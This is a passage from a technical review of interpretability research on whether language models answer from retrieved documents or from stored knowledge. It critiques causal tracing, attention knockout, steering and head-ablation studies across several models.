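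They then traced two models, Llama-2 7B and Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters), with and without the documents. Tracing with documents took hours, so they used 50 randomly chosen prompts. They restored MLP outputs and measured the raw change in the probability of the answer. Without documents, the last subject token in the question had an average indirect effect of 0.2 in Llama-2, which fits the standard account of recall. With documents, the effect fell to 0.0375. They concluded that models rely very little on their memory when they have a document. As further support, they cited the small effect of blocking attention to the question's subject.

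*Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ghosh, Seetharaman and colleagues, 2024), a short version of the work, reports larger falls in the effect, about tenfold in Llama-2 and about 35-fold in Phi-2. It describes causal tracing on over 1,200 samples, compared with 50 in the longer paper. The larger sample might explain the larger falls, but neither version compares the two sets of figures. The effect falls in both versions, but the size of the fall is uncertain by at least a factor of two.

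These numbers are weak evidence that stored knowledge is "minimally used." Wadhwa and colleagues added noise only to the subject in the runs without documents, but to both the subject and the entire document in the runs with them. Without a document, restoring one state repairs the only damaged part of a short prompt. With a document, roughly a hundred noised words remain, and the last position can still attend to all of them. The restored state might therefore recover less of the answer even if it carried as much stored knowledge as before.

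The experiment corrupted both the subject and the document because, with only the subject corrupted, the model could have read "Dublin" in the document, leaving little to restore. But with the document corrupted too, restoring the subject's state shows only whether memory could supply the answer when there is nothing legible to copy. The original question was whether the model draws on memory when it has a readable document.

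Zhang and Nanda found that the choice of tokens to corrupt can greatly change the results. In the task with John and Mary, they missed most of the three heads that copy the right name when they corrupted the second mention of John. Almost every technique found all three when they instead corrupted the first mention of John and the name Mary.

The prompts also differed in their instructions. Only the version with documents included the instruction to complete the statement "given the context information and not prior knowledge". That instruction alone could have reduced the model's use of memory, since Jeripity Venkata found that instructions outweighed every other factor in newer models.

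It is also unclear how much of the restored state comes from the model's memory. The document comes before the question in these prompts, so the state at the question's subject can already contain information from the document, and even a large effect there wouldn't have proved recall. A small effect at this one site doesn't rule out recall by another route, which is a real possibility given the backup layers that Hochman and colleagues found.

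Wadhwa and colleagues also traced attention outputs. The traces looked similar with and without documents, and the last token mattered most in both. By the upper layers, the attention output at the last token can already contain the answer, so restoring it bypasses the noise. The similarity therefore does not show that the extra noise did no harm.

An experiment could settle whether the noise caused the drop. The researcher would add noise to both the document and the subject in one run, then restore the subject's state in that run twice, once from a clean run whose document contains the answer and once from a clean run whose document is the same length but omits it. If both states recovered equally little, the noise would explain the drop. If the second recovered much more, that would show that the state carries less of the stored answer when the document supplies it.

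Measuring reliance on memory would require leaving the document intact. For instance, the researcher could give the model a document that names a false birthplace for Boland, then replace the MLP outputs at her name in the question with those for another poet whose birthplace the model knows. The researcher would then measure how much the odds shift between the two poets' real birthplaces. Repeating the same replacement with a document that names no birthplace would show how much a stated answer weakens the effect of memory on the model's output.

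Wadhwa and colleagues may still be right that their models relied mostly on the documents. Behavioural tests of other models support this, since those models usually follow a sentence in the context even when it contradicts what they learned in training. The paper's causal tracing adds little to that evidence.

### Copying and relevance in ATLAS

Farahani and Johansson avoided the unequal corruption by always giving ATLAS a document. They used one experiment to find which states carry the answer when the model copies it, and another to find what makes the model copy.

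Both use the same log-ratio and question filter as before. About 1,250 questions across 27 relation templates passed. To average over sentences of different lengths, they sorted the tokens into 11 groups, such as the last subject token, the first answer token and the rest of the document. They restored MLP and attention outputs in windows of six layers.

The first experiment compared the original document with the edited one. The total effect was larger by 0.985 standard deviations (p = 0.00016) for questions where ATLAS switched to the replacement than for questions where it kept its stored answer. Part of this difference follows from the method, which sorts the questions by ATLAS's answer and then compares them on the probabilities behind that answer. The distribution for all questions together is more informative. It looked much like the distribution for questions where ATLAS switched,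 so ATLAS usually copied from the document.

The indirect effects were concentrated at the answer tokens and close to zero at the subject and relation tokens. Relation tokens here are all the tokens in the document except the subject and the answer. This experiment can't rule out that the other tokens matter, because the two documents differ only in the answer. The states at every other position therefore start out identical in both runs, and patching them has no effect until they pick up information about the answer. The result shows that the answer's identity largely stays at its own position until the model uses it.

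In the second experiment, the document now named the replacement throughout, and Farahani and Johansson added noise to either its subject tokens or its relation tokens. The total effect is how much more the model favours the replacement when those tokens are intact than when they are noised. Subject and relation tokens mattered about equally, with a statistically significant (p = 0.0036) but tiny difference of 0.069 standard deviations. In the tracing, the effects appeared at the subject and relation tokens in early layers and moved to the answer tokens in later ones.

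Farahani and Johansson interpret this as a sequence in which the model first judges whether the document is relevant and then extracts the answer. Noise on the subject tokens can affect other positions only after attention carries it there, so some movement from early subject tokens to later positions would occur in nearly any transformer. The more substantive finding is that the information ends up at the answer tokens, as if the model marks "Milan" as an answer about Sweden before copying it. Any check it makes is fairly crude, since ATLAS answered "Milan" from a sentence that said only that Milan was well-known in Sweden.

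To separate the contributions of MLPs and attention, they also measured path-specific effects. They restored a full residual-stream state as usual but held the MLP outputs at their values from the unrestored run. For example, if restoring a state changes the log-ratio by 4 normally but by only 1 with the MLP outputs held fixed, then three quarters of the effect depends on MLPs responding to the restored state. Holding attention outputs fixed instead gives the corresponding figure for attention.

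In the copying experiment, holding the MLPs fixed substantially reduced the effect of the answer tokens, especially in the middle layers, while attention played a minor part. Farahani and Johansson suggest that the MLPs translate the answer from the format used by ATLAS's encoder, which reads the text, into the one used by its decoder, which writes the answer, but they didn't test this explanation. Even so, the result means that MLPs can be central to copying, so a researcher who finds that an MLP matters in another study can't assume that the model was recalling a stored fact.

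They repeated the tracing on 20 passages that ATLAS had retrieved for each question. The answer tokens again dominated the copying experiment, and the subject tokens again affected whether the model copied. They ran this second check only for subject tokens, so the finding about relation tokens comes only from the templates. The experiments cover only ATLAS's language model, not its retriever.

### Newer models

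ATLAS learned to answer questions with retrieved passages of varying quality, so it may have learned to judge them differently from an ordinary language model. In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) studied three models without a retriever: Gemma2-2B, T5Gemma-2B and a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2. They used steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's states, rather than patching in a state from a matched run. The vector was the average difference between states for sentences that mention the replacement in passing and sentences that give it as the answer.

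The answer tokens were again decisive when Farahani and colleagues tried to make a model ignore a false document and return to its stored answer. They had to add 30 times the vector, and it worked only at those tokens. They argue that by the last token, the model has already accepted the document. Subtracting three times the vector made models copy from vague sentences they would otherwise ignore, and this worked at the subject, the answer or the last token.

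They conclude that copying is easier to induce than recall. Inducing copying did take a weaker push and reduced fluency less, but it did not succeed more often. At the best layer on PopQA questions, the strong push got Gemma2 to give the stored answer 66% of the time, while the weak one got it to copy 34% of the time. The prompt may also have created some of the difference, since it told the models to copy an answer from the context if there was one and to use their own knowledge otherwise. A vector at 30 times its natural size may also put the model into states it never reaches in normal use.

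*How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (Shih, Winnicki and Cao, 2026) uses only values that occur naturally. Its prompts present the same false claim either as "The grass is definitely purple" or as "There is an unverified rumor that the grass is purple". Because the claim and the question stay the same, the comparison avoids the imbalance in Wadhwa and colleagues' design. On 24 test subjects, the change in wording alone produced an 89-percentage-point difference in how often Qwen2.5-7B followed the context.

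They first found the direction $s$ in which the model's states differ, on average, between confident and doubtful wording, using prompts where the claim was true. They then swapped only the component of each state along that direction:

$$h'_{\text{low}} = h_{\text{low}} + (z_{\text{high}} - z_{\text{low}})\,s$$

Here $h_{\text{low}}$ is the state for the doubtful prompt, and each $z$ is a state's position along $s$. They made this swap across eight layers, giving the doubtful prompt the confident value and vice versa. The gap in how often the model followed the context shrank by 68% in Qwen2.5-7B, 56% in Llama-3.1-8B and 30% in OLMo-2-7B, while swaps along random directions had almost no effect. These percentages combine both swaps, so a component that carried the whole effect would reverse the gap, giving 200%. Each swap in Qwen therefore moved the model, on average, about a third of the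 way to the other prompt's rate of following the context.

The study also shows that changing a single layer may reveal little. In a version with facts about countries and US states, Shih and colleagues could use the model's internal states to distinguish confident from doubtful prompts almost perfectly. But changing any one layer, using a direction learned from the other kind of fact, shifted the model's choices by at most about 4 percentage points of a 45-to-49-point gap. The effect was small partly because the direction came from another task, so changing only one layer doesn't fully explain it.

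Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, compared a model's internal states on passages that support its stored answer with its states on passages edited to contradict that answer. They learned the main direction of difference from one set of questions, then moved the states along that direction on other questions, at the last position the prompts share. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, moving the early layers had no detectable effect, while moving the middle or late layers could shift the model's preference toward either the stored answer or the passage's answer. In OLMo-2-7B, the intervention flipped 215 of the 500 answers that had followed memory. The model still answered correctly 97% of the time when the passage agreed with memory, so the intervention hadn't simply broken it.

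The size of the difference between the two states predicted the source of Llama's answers better than position along the direction that Yu and colleagues used to change its choices. On 112 questions, size separated document-based answers from memory-based ones with a score of 0.96, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, while position along the direction scored 0.59. A monitoring tool that accurately predicts the source may therefore rely on a signal that is of little use for changing it. Yu and colleagues also point out that testing a model with a conflict between document and memory doesn't identify the source of its original answer, when the two agreed. Patching between contradictory documents has the same limit.

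A model's parameters may store more than one answer to the same question. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) trained four models on contradictory texts, then replaced attention outputs in each model with those from a copy that hadn't seen the contradictions. For invented biographies, patching the best layer flipped 21% to 67% of the answers, depending on the model. For real-world facts, the rate was lower for every model, ranging from 14% to 43%. The prompts contained no documents, but the drop is a reason to be cautious about tracing results from tidy artificial facts. If a model stores several answers, a log-ratio that tracks one of them can also miss another that the model is recalling.

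Mixture-of-experts models complicate the idea of restoring a component because each layer has many alternative MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for every token. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) traced recall without documents in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128 experts per layer for each token, and Mixtral 8x7B, which uses 2 of 8. They added noise to the subject, restored the combined output of one layer's experts at the last position, and then restored the contributions of individual experts.

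In Qwen3, one expert in layer 44 accounted for 51% of the layer's average effect and did far better than other active experts in that layer. In Mixtral, the most promising expert on the first half of the facts did worse than other active experts on the second half. The router's chosen pair did better than other pairs, so the effect came from the combination. Successfully restoring a whole layer doesn't show whether the effect comes from one expert or a combination.

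Lu and colleagues held the router's choices fixed when they measured each expert, so their figures exclude any effect of sending a token to different experts. This could matter for RAG because changing "Stockholm" to "Milan" may change which experts process the answer token, and an expert that was active in one run may have no corresponding output in the other. A study of retrieved documents in mixture-of-experts models would need to report how often the routing changes and patch the router's choices separately from the experts' outputs.

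## Blocking attention to the document or the question

Attention knockout blocks attention between chosen positions and measures how the probability of the answer changes. It tests the routes by which information moves between positions, whereas patching tests whether an internal state can carry an answer. In RAG, one obvious route to block is from the document to the last position, which could copy an answer from the document. Another is from the question's subject to the last position, which could pick up an answer recalled from the model's parameters at the subject.

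### How a knockout works

For each position, an attention head computes a raw score for every position it can read, and the softmax function turns those scores into weights that sum to one. Language models already mask some scores at this step, because a position mustn't read the words that come after it. Geva and colleagues, who introduced attention knockout, extended the mask to earlier positions of their choice:

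$$A_{rc} = \frac{\exp(s_{rc} + M_{rc})}{\sum_j \exp(s_{rj} + M_{rj})}$$

Here $s_{rc}$ is the raw score that the reading position $r$ gives to position $c$. The mask $M_{rc}$ is 0 if the researcher allows the connection and minus infinity if not. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so a blocked position gets no weight. Geva and colleagues applied the mask to every head in a window of neighbouring layers, nine in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Sliding the window through the model also shows at which layers each connection matters. Blocking the words outside the subject lowered the answer's probability by 35–45%, and this drop came in earlier layers than the drop from blocking the subject.

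The weights must still sum to one, so the remaining ones grow. Suppose the document names Milan as the capital of Sweden, and the last position in one head has these invented weights:

| What the last position reads | Normal run | "Milan" blocked |
|---|---|---|
| "Milan" in the document | 0.50 | 0 |
| "Sweden" in the question | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Everything else | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The head now takes in twice as much from "Sweden". If Stockholm becomes more likely, part of the increase may come from this stronger signal rather than from the loss of Milan. Geva and colleagues mention a related method that zeroes the vector a position would have sent. This blocks the same information without changing the other attention weights, so running both methods would show how much the increase in those weights affects the result. Blocking a random stretch of text of the same length is a weaker check, because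 the model may have given that text little attention weight to begin with.

### Information that takes another route

Suppose that in layer 5 the word "capital" in the question attends to "Milan", and that in layer 12 the last position attends to "capital". Blocking the last position from "Milan" in every layer won't stop the name from arriving. The choice of cut determines which routes remain:

| Blocked in all layers | How "Milan" can still reach the last position |
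|---|---|
| Last position to "Milan" | Through any later word in the document or question |
| Last position to the whole document | Through the question |
| Everything after the document to the whole document | No route remains |

The third cut is almost the same as deleting the document, so the model should give roughly its closed-book answer. If it doesn't, the researcher should suspect a bug.

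Blocking attention in only some layers can also let information through. If the block covers layers 10 to 14, information about "Milan" may already have reached the last position in layer 8. Geva and colleagues say they block several layers at once because of this leakage.

Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) encountered the problem with questions about pictures in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*. They tested Qwen3-VL-8B on 250 yes/no items and blocked attention from the answer position to various parts of the prompt in all 36 layers. When the question came after the picture, blocking the question lowered accuracy from 58.8% to 53.2%, while blocking a random stretch of text lowered it by 0.8 points. They explain that the model could still get the question from the few tokens between the question and the answer, which had already attended to it. If guessing scores 50%, though, blocking the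 question removed nearly two thirds of the model's advantage over guessing.

Blocking attention to the picture in the same layout had no effect on accuracy. The model needed some information from the picture to beat guessing, so that information probably reached the answer through the question, which came later in the prompt and could still attend to the picture. A researcher who ran only this test could have concluded that the picture didn't matter, and the same mistake is easy to make with a document that precedes the question.

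### The first knockouts on RAG

Wadhwa and colleagues applied knockouts to Llama-2 and Phi-2, using the same synthetic documents as in their tracing experiment. With a document in the prompt, blocking attention from the last position to the question's subject lowered the answer's probability by less than 5% in both models.

They also report larger drops of 20% in Llama-2 and 25% in Phi-2, but the two versions of the work disagree about which cut produced them. In the long paper, the main text is unclear, but the figure caption attributes these drops to blocking the answer tokens in the document. In the short version, Ghosh and colleagues attribute them to blocking the subject when there is no document. The long paper's appendix covers that second experiment and gives very different results for it, a drop of 95% in Llama-2 and nearly 60% in Phi-2. The short version has no figures or appendix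 to support its account, so the long paper's is much more likely to be right. On that reading, the results are:

| What the last position can't read | Document in the prompt | Drop in Llama-2 | Drop in Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject in the question | No | 95% | Nearly 60% |
| Subject in the question | Yes | Under 5% | Under 5% |
| Answer in the document | Yes | 20% | 25% |

The first two rows show that the last position's direct connection to the question's subject matters far less once there is a document. Wadhwa and colleagues go further, concluding that the last position then doesn't use the subject and relies solely on the document. "Solely" is too strong, because at least three quarters of the answer's probability survived when the last position couldn't attend to the answer in the document. The surviving probability may have come through later words that had already attended to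 "Dublin", from clues such as "Ireland" and "Trinity College", or from the model's memory.

The model could also have used its memory despite the subject cut. The document about Eavan Boland opens with her name and repeats it later. The model could have recalled her birthplace at those mentions, and the last position could still attend to them. Because the document and the model's memory both supplied the answer, either could also have made up for the loss of the other. Blocking both routes in the same run would have tested this. If each cut alone has little effect but the two together have a large one, the model has two sufficient sources.

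### Attention contributions

In the same paper, Wadhwa and colleagues measure how much each token adds to the last position. This attention contribution is the vector that the head would pass on from the token, multiplied by the token's attention weight, and they report its length. About 70% of layers contributed almost nothing, so they compared only the top 5% of contributions.

| Mean attention contribution | Llama-2 | Phi-2 |
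|---|---|---|
| Question's subject, no document | 9.01 | 72.60 |
| Question's subject, with document | 5.61 | 10.67 |
| Answer in the document | 7.12 | 20.89 |

These are observations of a normal run, so they can't show what the answer depended on. We should also expect some of the fall in the subject's contribution, because the document added about a hundred tokens that compete for the same total softmax weight. An unrelated document would probably have lowered it too, and comparing the two would show how much of the fall is due to dilution.

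The answer's advantage over the subject is also smaller than the paper suggests. The figure caption gives a ratio of 5, but the ratio of the reported means is 1.3 for Llama-2 and 2 for Phi-2.

### Named and pictured entities

All of these cuts change what the last position reads. A document could also affect memory earlier, by changing what the model computes at the subject. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick, 2026) tested this in vision-language models, which take images as well as text.

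Paraselli and colleagues gave each model a short text with one false fact, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo, followed by either the entity's name or a picture of it, and then a question. They instructed the model to use both the context and its own knowledge, whereas Wadhwa and colleagues had instructed theirs to leave prior knowledge out. They kept a question only if the model could identify the entity from a picture and, when there was no conflicting text, answered correctly both from the name and from the picture. They used a second language model, Llama-3-8B, to classify each reply as matching the tested model's memory, the supplied text or neither.

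The table gives the percentage of answers that came from memory, for three of the eight kinds of fact and four of the seven models.

| Model | Building's country (name / picture) | Celebrity's occupation (name / picture) | Artwork's artist (name / picture) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.23 / 83.04 | 9.65 / 24.56 | 5.56 / 37.41 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21.81 / 34.80 | 25.61 / 60.67 | 3.95 / 52.19 |
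| Ministral-3-8B | 88.76 / 98.88 | 48.91 / 77.17 | 25.93 / 74.54 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 3.59 / 2.94 | 11.57 / 13.22 | 13.10 / 6.67 |

For Gemma-3-12B, 224 questions about which country a building is in passed the filter. The model answered 5 of them from memory when it read the building's name and 186 when it saw a picture, although the facts and the false text were the same in both cases. This gap of 81 percentage points is the largest in the study, and the next largest is 49. For several other kinds of fact, including birth years, most models showed little or no gap. The filter removed 96% of the original building questions for Gemma-3-12B, mainly because the model couldn't name the buildings, so the result applies to landmarks it knows well.

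### Switching off recall at the entity

To find the source of the memory answers, Paraselli and colleagues switched off the MLPs at the entity's positions, five neighbouring layers at a time. For a named entity, these are the tokens of the name, and for a pictured one, they are all the picture's positions. The researchers tested the first three models in the table on the three kinds of fact shown there, and measured the margin between the two answers. The margin is Farahani and Johansson's log-ratio with the sign reversed, so a positive value means the model favours the memory answer.

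For pictured entities, switching off early MLPs moved Qwen and Gemma strongly towards the text's answer. In Ministral, the largest shift came around layers 9 to 14. The effect was much smaller for named entities in all three models. The MLPs at the picture's positions therefore help produce the answer from memory, as they do when there is no document. Those at a name's positions contribute much less when the text contradicts memory.

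The comparison between pictures and names isn't quite even, because a picture takes up far more positions and the same intervention therefore disables more of the model. The effect was clearest with windows of five or eight layers, and in Gemma smaller windows shifted the answers for pictures slightly towards memory.

### Weak recall or suppressed recall

Paraselli and colleagues considered two explanations for the difference. One is that the MLPs always recall less from a name than from a picture, so information from the text easily overrides what they add. The other is that recall is about equally strong for both, but when the entity is a name, its positions take in information from the contradicting text in early layers, and this suppresses the MLPs that would have recalled the fact.

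To decide between them, they blocked only the entity's positions from attending to the supplied text in layers 0 to $k$, for each value of $k$. The rest of the question and the last position could still attend to the text, so the model could still copy "Tokyo".

Blocking attention could change the answer without involving the MLPs, for instance by keeping the word "Tokyo" out of the entity's vector. They therefore ran each test again with the same block, but replaced the MLP outputs at the entity with those saved from the clean run, in which the entity could read the text. This resembles Farahani and Johansson's path-specific test in ATLAS. Invented numbers for one named entity show the logic:

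| Run | Can the name read the text? | MLP outputs at the name | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Yes | Its own | −3.0 |
| Blocked | No | Its own | 2.0 |
| Blocked, MLPs restored | No | From the clean run | −2.5 |

Blocking attention moves the margin by 5 towards memory, and restoring the MLP outputs undoes 4.5 of that, so 90% of the effect in this example depends on how the MLPs respond to the block. If the MLPs were weak at names regardless of context, restoring their outputs would make little difference.

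In the real experiment, when entities were named, the block shifted all three models strongly towards memory, and restoring the MLP outputs removed most of that shift. When entities were pictured, the block had only a small effect, and restoring the outputs changed little more. Paraselli and colleagues conclude that attention to the text suppresses recall at names but mostly not at pictures.

In the clean run, the MLPs had processed a vector that already contained information from the text. The restored outputs may therefore have lacked the stored fact, as the suppression account requires, or they may have actively promoted "Tokyo". Farahani and Johansson found MLPs doing something like the latter when ATLAS copied an answer. The earlier test is evidence against promotion here, because switching off MLPs that promoted "Tokyo" should have pushed the model clearly towards memory, but switching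 off the MLPs had little effect for names. Measuring the stored fact's strength directly in the MLP outputs, with and without the text, would be a more decisive test.

Gemma-3-27B is a useful comparison because it behaved almost the same with names and pictures. Switching off its MLPs had a much smaller effect with pictures than it did in the other models, and blocking attention to the text made it rely more on memory with both names and pictures. The model therefore suppresses recall in both cases, as expected if the explanation is correct.

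Suppression doesn't explain every case of a model following the text. For birth years, the three smaller models almost always gave the text's answer, whether the entity was named or pictured, and switching off the entity's MLPs didn't move them further towards it. Those MLPs apparently weren't promoting the stored year, so there was nothing for the text to suppress. Ministral-3-8B, by contrast, answered 89% of the questions about named buildings from memory, so any suppression there was usually too weak to change the answer.

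The timing is consistent with other work on conflicts. Fouilhé and colleagues translated the last position's vector into words at each layer and found that the two answers separate decisively only in the second half of the network. Suppression at the subject could happen well before then, because the last position collects information from the subject only afterwards.

### Whether pictures are recognised too late

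Paraselli and colleagues propose that suppression fails for pictures because the model takes more layers to recognise a pictured entity. By the time it could connect the picture to "Eiffel Tower" in the text, the MLPs have already recalled Paris.

They tested this with back-patching, a method from *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024). That paper studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". A model has to identify John Lennon before it can recall Yoko Ono, and by then it may have passed the layers that store the second fact. Back-patching copies a state from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same position and resumes the computation from there, which gives the model more layers in which to recall the second fact. It corrected up to 66% of the prompts that a model had got wrong, but this is an upper limit, because a prompt counted as corrected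 if any of the many choices of layers produced the right answer.

Paraselli and colleagues ran each model without the false text and took the states at the picture's positions from the second half of the layers. They then inserted these states at the first layer of a run with the false text. In all three models, the rate of memory answers fell towards the rate for named entities. In Gemma this happened with states from fairly early in the second half, while in Ministral it happened only with states from later layers. With states from around layer 30 onwards, Ministral increasingly gave neither the memory answer nor the false text's answer.

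The result fits the theory, but the inserted states could produce the same pattern simply by making the picture unrecognisable. The model would then have a question about an unknown building and a text that mentions only Tokyo, so it would probably answer Tokyo. Counting replies that match neither answer can't detect this. Inserting late states from a picture of a different building would help distinguish the two explanations. If the model still switched to Tokyo, the patch would not be working by helping it recognise the Eiffel Tower.

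*Too Late to Recall*, which Paraselli and colleagues cite for slow recognition, also partly conflicts with their account. It found late recognition in three models from the LLaVA family. But in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, two of the three models that Paraselli and colleagues examined, probes identified the pictured object with high accuracy from the earliest layers, and early processing at the picture's positions contributed to factual recall much as it does for names. The probes distinguished 50 everyday image categories and were applied to the question's positions rather than the picture's, so they don't show how quickly these models recognise a landmark. Back-patching also did poorly in the LLaVA models, where late recognition is best established. It recovered 13% of the questions that the models had failed, compared with 16% for a control that inserted MLP outputs from the text-only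 model at random positions.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a further reason for caution in *Layer-Order Inversion*. They attribute failures on multi-step questions to insufficient recall or extraction. They found that in four-step questions, Llama 3 8B's final answer became readable earlier, on average, than the first intermediate entity. If they are right, back-patching may help by giving the model a second chance at recall, so its success doesn't necessarily mean that an entity arrived too late. However, they saw no such reversal in two-step questions, the kind Biran and colleagues studied.

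A mismatch between how the text and the question present the entity explains the evidence better than slow recognition alone. Paraselli and colleagues replaced the name in the false text with a picture, so that it read "The entity pictured is located in Tokyo". Memory answers then rose in all three models when the question named the entity. When the question used a picture, memory answers fell if the text used the same picture, but this effect was weaker if the text used a different picture of the same entity. The model can match identical pictures without recognising the entity in them. Slow recognition may still be one cause of the mismatch between a name and a picture.

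Asking the models to reason first didn't reliably help. The prompt required them to write the entity's name before answering, which should have given them a name to compare with the text. The gap between pictures and names stayed at 27 percentage points in Qwen and 31 in Ministral. In Gemma it shrank by 11 points to 16, but mainly because the model answered from memory more often when given names.

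### Why the question's subject seemed to matter so little

Suppression is another possible explanation for Wadhwa and colleagues' small effect. Blocking attention from the last position to the question's subject may have had an effect of under 5% because the document had already reduced what the model recalled at the subject. If so, the subject is one of the places where the document acts on memory, and blocking attention at the last position comes too late to reveal it. Farahani and colleagues found a similar limit with steering, as they could return models to their stored answers only by changing the document's answer tokens.

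Paraselli and colleagues also found that extending their block from the middle layers to the later ones slightly reduced the preference for memory, although it stayed well above its level in the clean run. They suggest that the model may recall facts at the entity's name in the supplied text, and that later layers then retrieve those facts by attending to the text. If so, some of the document's measured contribution in a knockout is stored knowledge that the model recalled while reading the document.

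Paraselli and colleagues tested only documents that contradict memory, so it is unclear whether suppression also occurs when the document agrees with memory, as it did in Wadhwa and colleagues' prompts. Some evidence suggests that a contradiction isn't necessary. Jeripity Venkata cites work by Cheng and colleagues (2024) in which six models disregarded an answer they had learned in training in over 60% of cases when the prompt contained a passage, even an irrelevant one. But extra text doesn't always weaken memory. Fouilhé and colleagues placed true statements about other capitals after a false statement about one capital. As the added text grew longer, Pythia models of nearly every size gave the false answer less often.

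Combining the two knockouts would test the case where the document and the model's parametric knowledge agree. With a document that correctly gives Boland's birthplace, the researcher would block her name in the question from reading the document, and then also block the last position from reading her name. If the second block now caused a drop much larger than 5%, the document had been suppressing recall that the model would otherwise have used. In both runs, the researcher would also have to block the last position from reading the answer in the document, because otherwise the model could copy "Dublin" and hide the difference.

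## Switching off or scaling individual attention heads

The knockouts above block a connection in every head of a layer at once. To find out which heads carry the document's answer and which carry the stored one, researchers intervene on single heads:

1. Give the model questions on which document and memory disagree, and score each head by how much it favours either answer.
2. Remove the highest-scoring heads by setting their output to zero, or multiply their output by some factor, and see whether the answers to new questions change.
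3. Remove the same number of randomly chosen heads, since removing any part of a model may damage it.

A head that favours the document's answer is a context head, and one that favours the stored answer is a memory head. Both labels apply only to the conditions tested.

### One head and the world's capitals

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) showed how much a single head can matter. They combined 248 countries with one another's capitals to make 62,992 prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland?" Their main model, Pythia-1.4B, has 384 heads.

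Because the residual stream is a sum, they could calculate how much each head directly adds to the two answers:

$$\Delta_h = (u_{\text{Warsaw}} - u_{\text{London}}) \cdot o_h$$

Here $o_h$ is the vector that head $h$ adds at the last position, and each $u$ is the vector the model uses to score that word. A positive value means the head favours Warsaw. The formula omits any effect a head has by changing the input to later layers.

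They used 200 prompts to choose one memory head and one context head, then multiplied each head's output by a factor $\alpha$. An $\alpha$ of 1 changes nothing, 0 removes the head, and a negative value reverses its output. For the memory head, −0.7 worked best. Over all the prompts, it raised the share of answers naming the document's city from 26% to 86.2% (88% in the abstract) and cut the share naming the memorized city from 43% to 4%.

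Originally, about 31% of answers named neither city, and afterwards only about 10% did. Roughly a third of the increase in answers matching the document therefore came from prompts where the model hadn't initially given the memorized answer.

Pushing the model towards memory was harder than pushing it towards the context. Strengthening the memory head raised the share of memorized answers to only 50%. Farahani and colleagues later found the same asymmetry with steering vectors.

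The memory head is also specialised, as the words it promotes most strongly are largely geographical. When Yu and colleagues scaled the same head by the same factor on CounterFact, which covers many kinds of fact, both memorized and document answers became less common and invalid answers became more common. The head probably supplies geographical facts rather than controlling whether the model relies on its memory. Fouilhé and colleagues confirmed most of the study's behavioural findings on 31 models but didn't repeat the head interventions.

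### Removing groups of heads

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) removed whole groups of memory heads and context heads in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*. To score a head, they held all other heads fixed and replaced that head's output with the one it produced when the prompt had a placeholder instead of the false capital.

Averaged over eight models, removing context heads raised the share of memory-based answers about capitals from 49.7% to 93.7%. Removing memory heads raised the share of document-based answers from 50.3% to 88.8%. Restoring recall was therefore no harder than inducing copying, so the asymmetry in the other two studies may come from their methods.

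The same heads also affected other relations, but unevenly. In LLaMA2-7B, memory answers about official languages rose from 18.8% to 73.7%. In GPT-2 XL, memory answers about continents rose only from 41.5% to 53.1%. Jin and colleagues warn that the heads may have other functions, and say they didn't measure how removing the heads affects the model's general abilities.

### Comparing answers with and without a document

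In *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025) tested newer, instruction-tuned models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B). They ranked the heads on NQ-Swap, a set of 4,746 search-engine questions paired with passages that were edited to state a false answer by substituting entities.

Their method works backwards from the answer's score and divides it among the parts of the network that produced it. They ranked each head by its average contribution when the model gives the document's false answer, minus its average contribution when the model answers correctly without a document. They treated the top 100 heads as context heads and the bottom 100 as memory heads (Llama has 1,024 heads in total).

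They then removed heads and measured recall, the share of the expected answer's words that appear in the reply. They tested context heads with documents and memory heads without documents. In Llama, removing 20 heads cut recall by 13.86% to 63.84%, depending on the setting, and removing 100 cut it by 44.26% to 68.66%. The heads ranked on NQ-Swap were also important on TriviaQA, a different question set.

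They also removed each group in the setting where it should matter less:

| Heads removed | Answers with a document | Answers without a document |
|---|---|---|
| Context heads | Large drop | Smaller but clear drop |
| Memory heads | Little change, with a slight gain when the document was false | Large drop |
| Random heads | Almost no change | Almost no change |

The last row shows that the effect depends on which heads are removed. We would expect the slight gain with false documents if memory heads compete with the document.

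But a fall in recall doesn't show that the model switched to the other source, so a study needs to count answers from both sources, as Jin and colleagues did.

The ranking has a similar weakness. Only one of the two kinds of prompt contains a long passage, so a head that helps the model process long text could rank as a context head even if it doesn't favour the document's answer.

### Why context heads matter without a document

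Removing context heads made answers worse even when there was no document. Kahardipraja and colleagues suspected that many of these heads process the question, which the model must also do to recall an answer from its parameters. They looked for two specialised groups: task heads, which represent what is being asked, and retrieval heads, which copy the answer from the text.

Researchers tested the task heads by giving Llama a short biography followed by a question, such as where the person was educated, and saving the outputs of 40 task heads. They then amplified these outputs and inserted them into a run on another person's biography, with no question. The outputs carried the question over, and Llama gave the second person's corresponding detail 95% of the time, compared with 18% when the outputs came from random heads.

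They inserted a poem's title into a biography and forced the retrieval heads' attention onto it. Llama reproduced the title 93% of the time, compared with 16% for random heads.

Memory heads carried facts about a person. Kahardipraja and colleagues saved the heads' outputs on the prompt "John Backus was born in" and inserted them into a question about Helena Bonham Carter's occupation. Llama answered "computer scientist", Backus's occupation. This method recovered the original person's details 44% of the time in Mistral and 35% in Gemma, compared with 13% and 7% for random heads.

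These experiments explain the drop seen when there is no document. They also show that the term "context head" covers at least two functions, of which only copying depends on the document. In Mistral and Gemma, some task heads ranked on the memory side.

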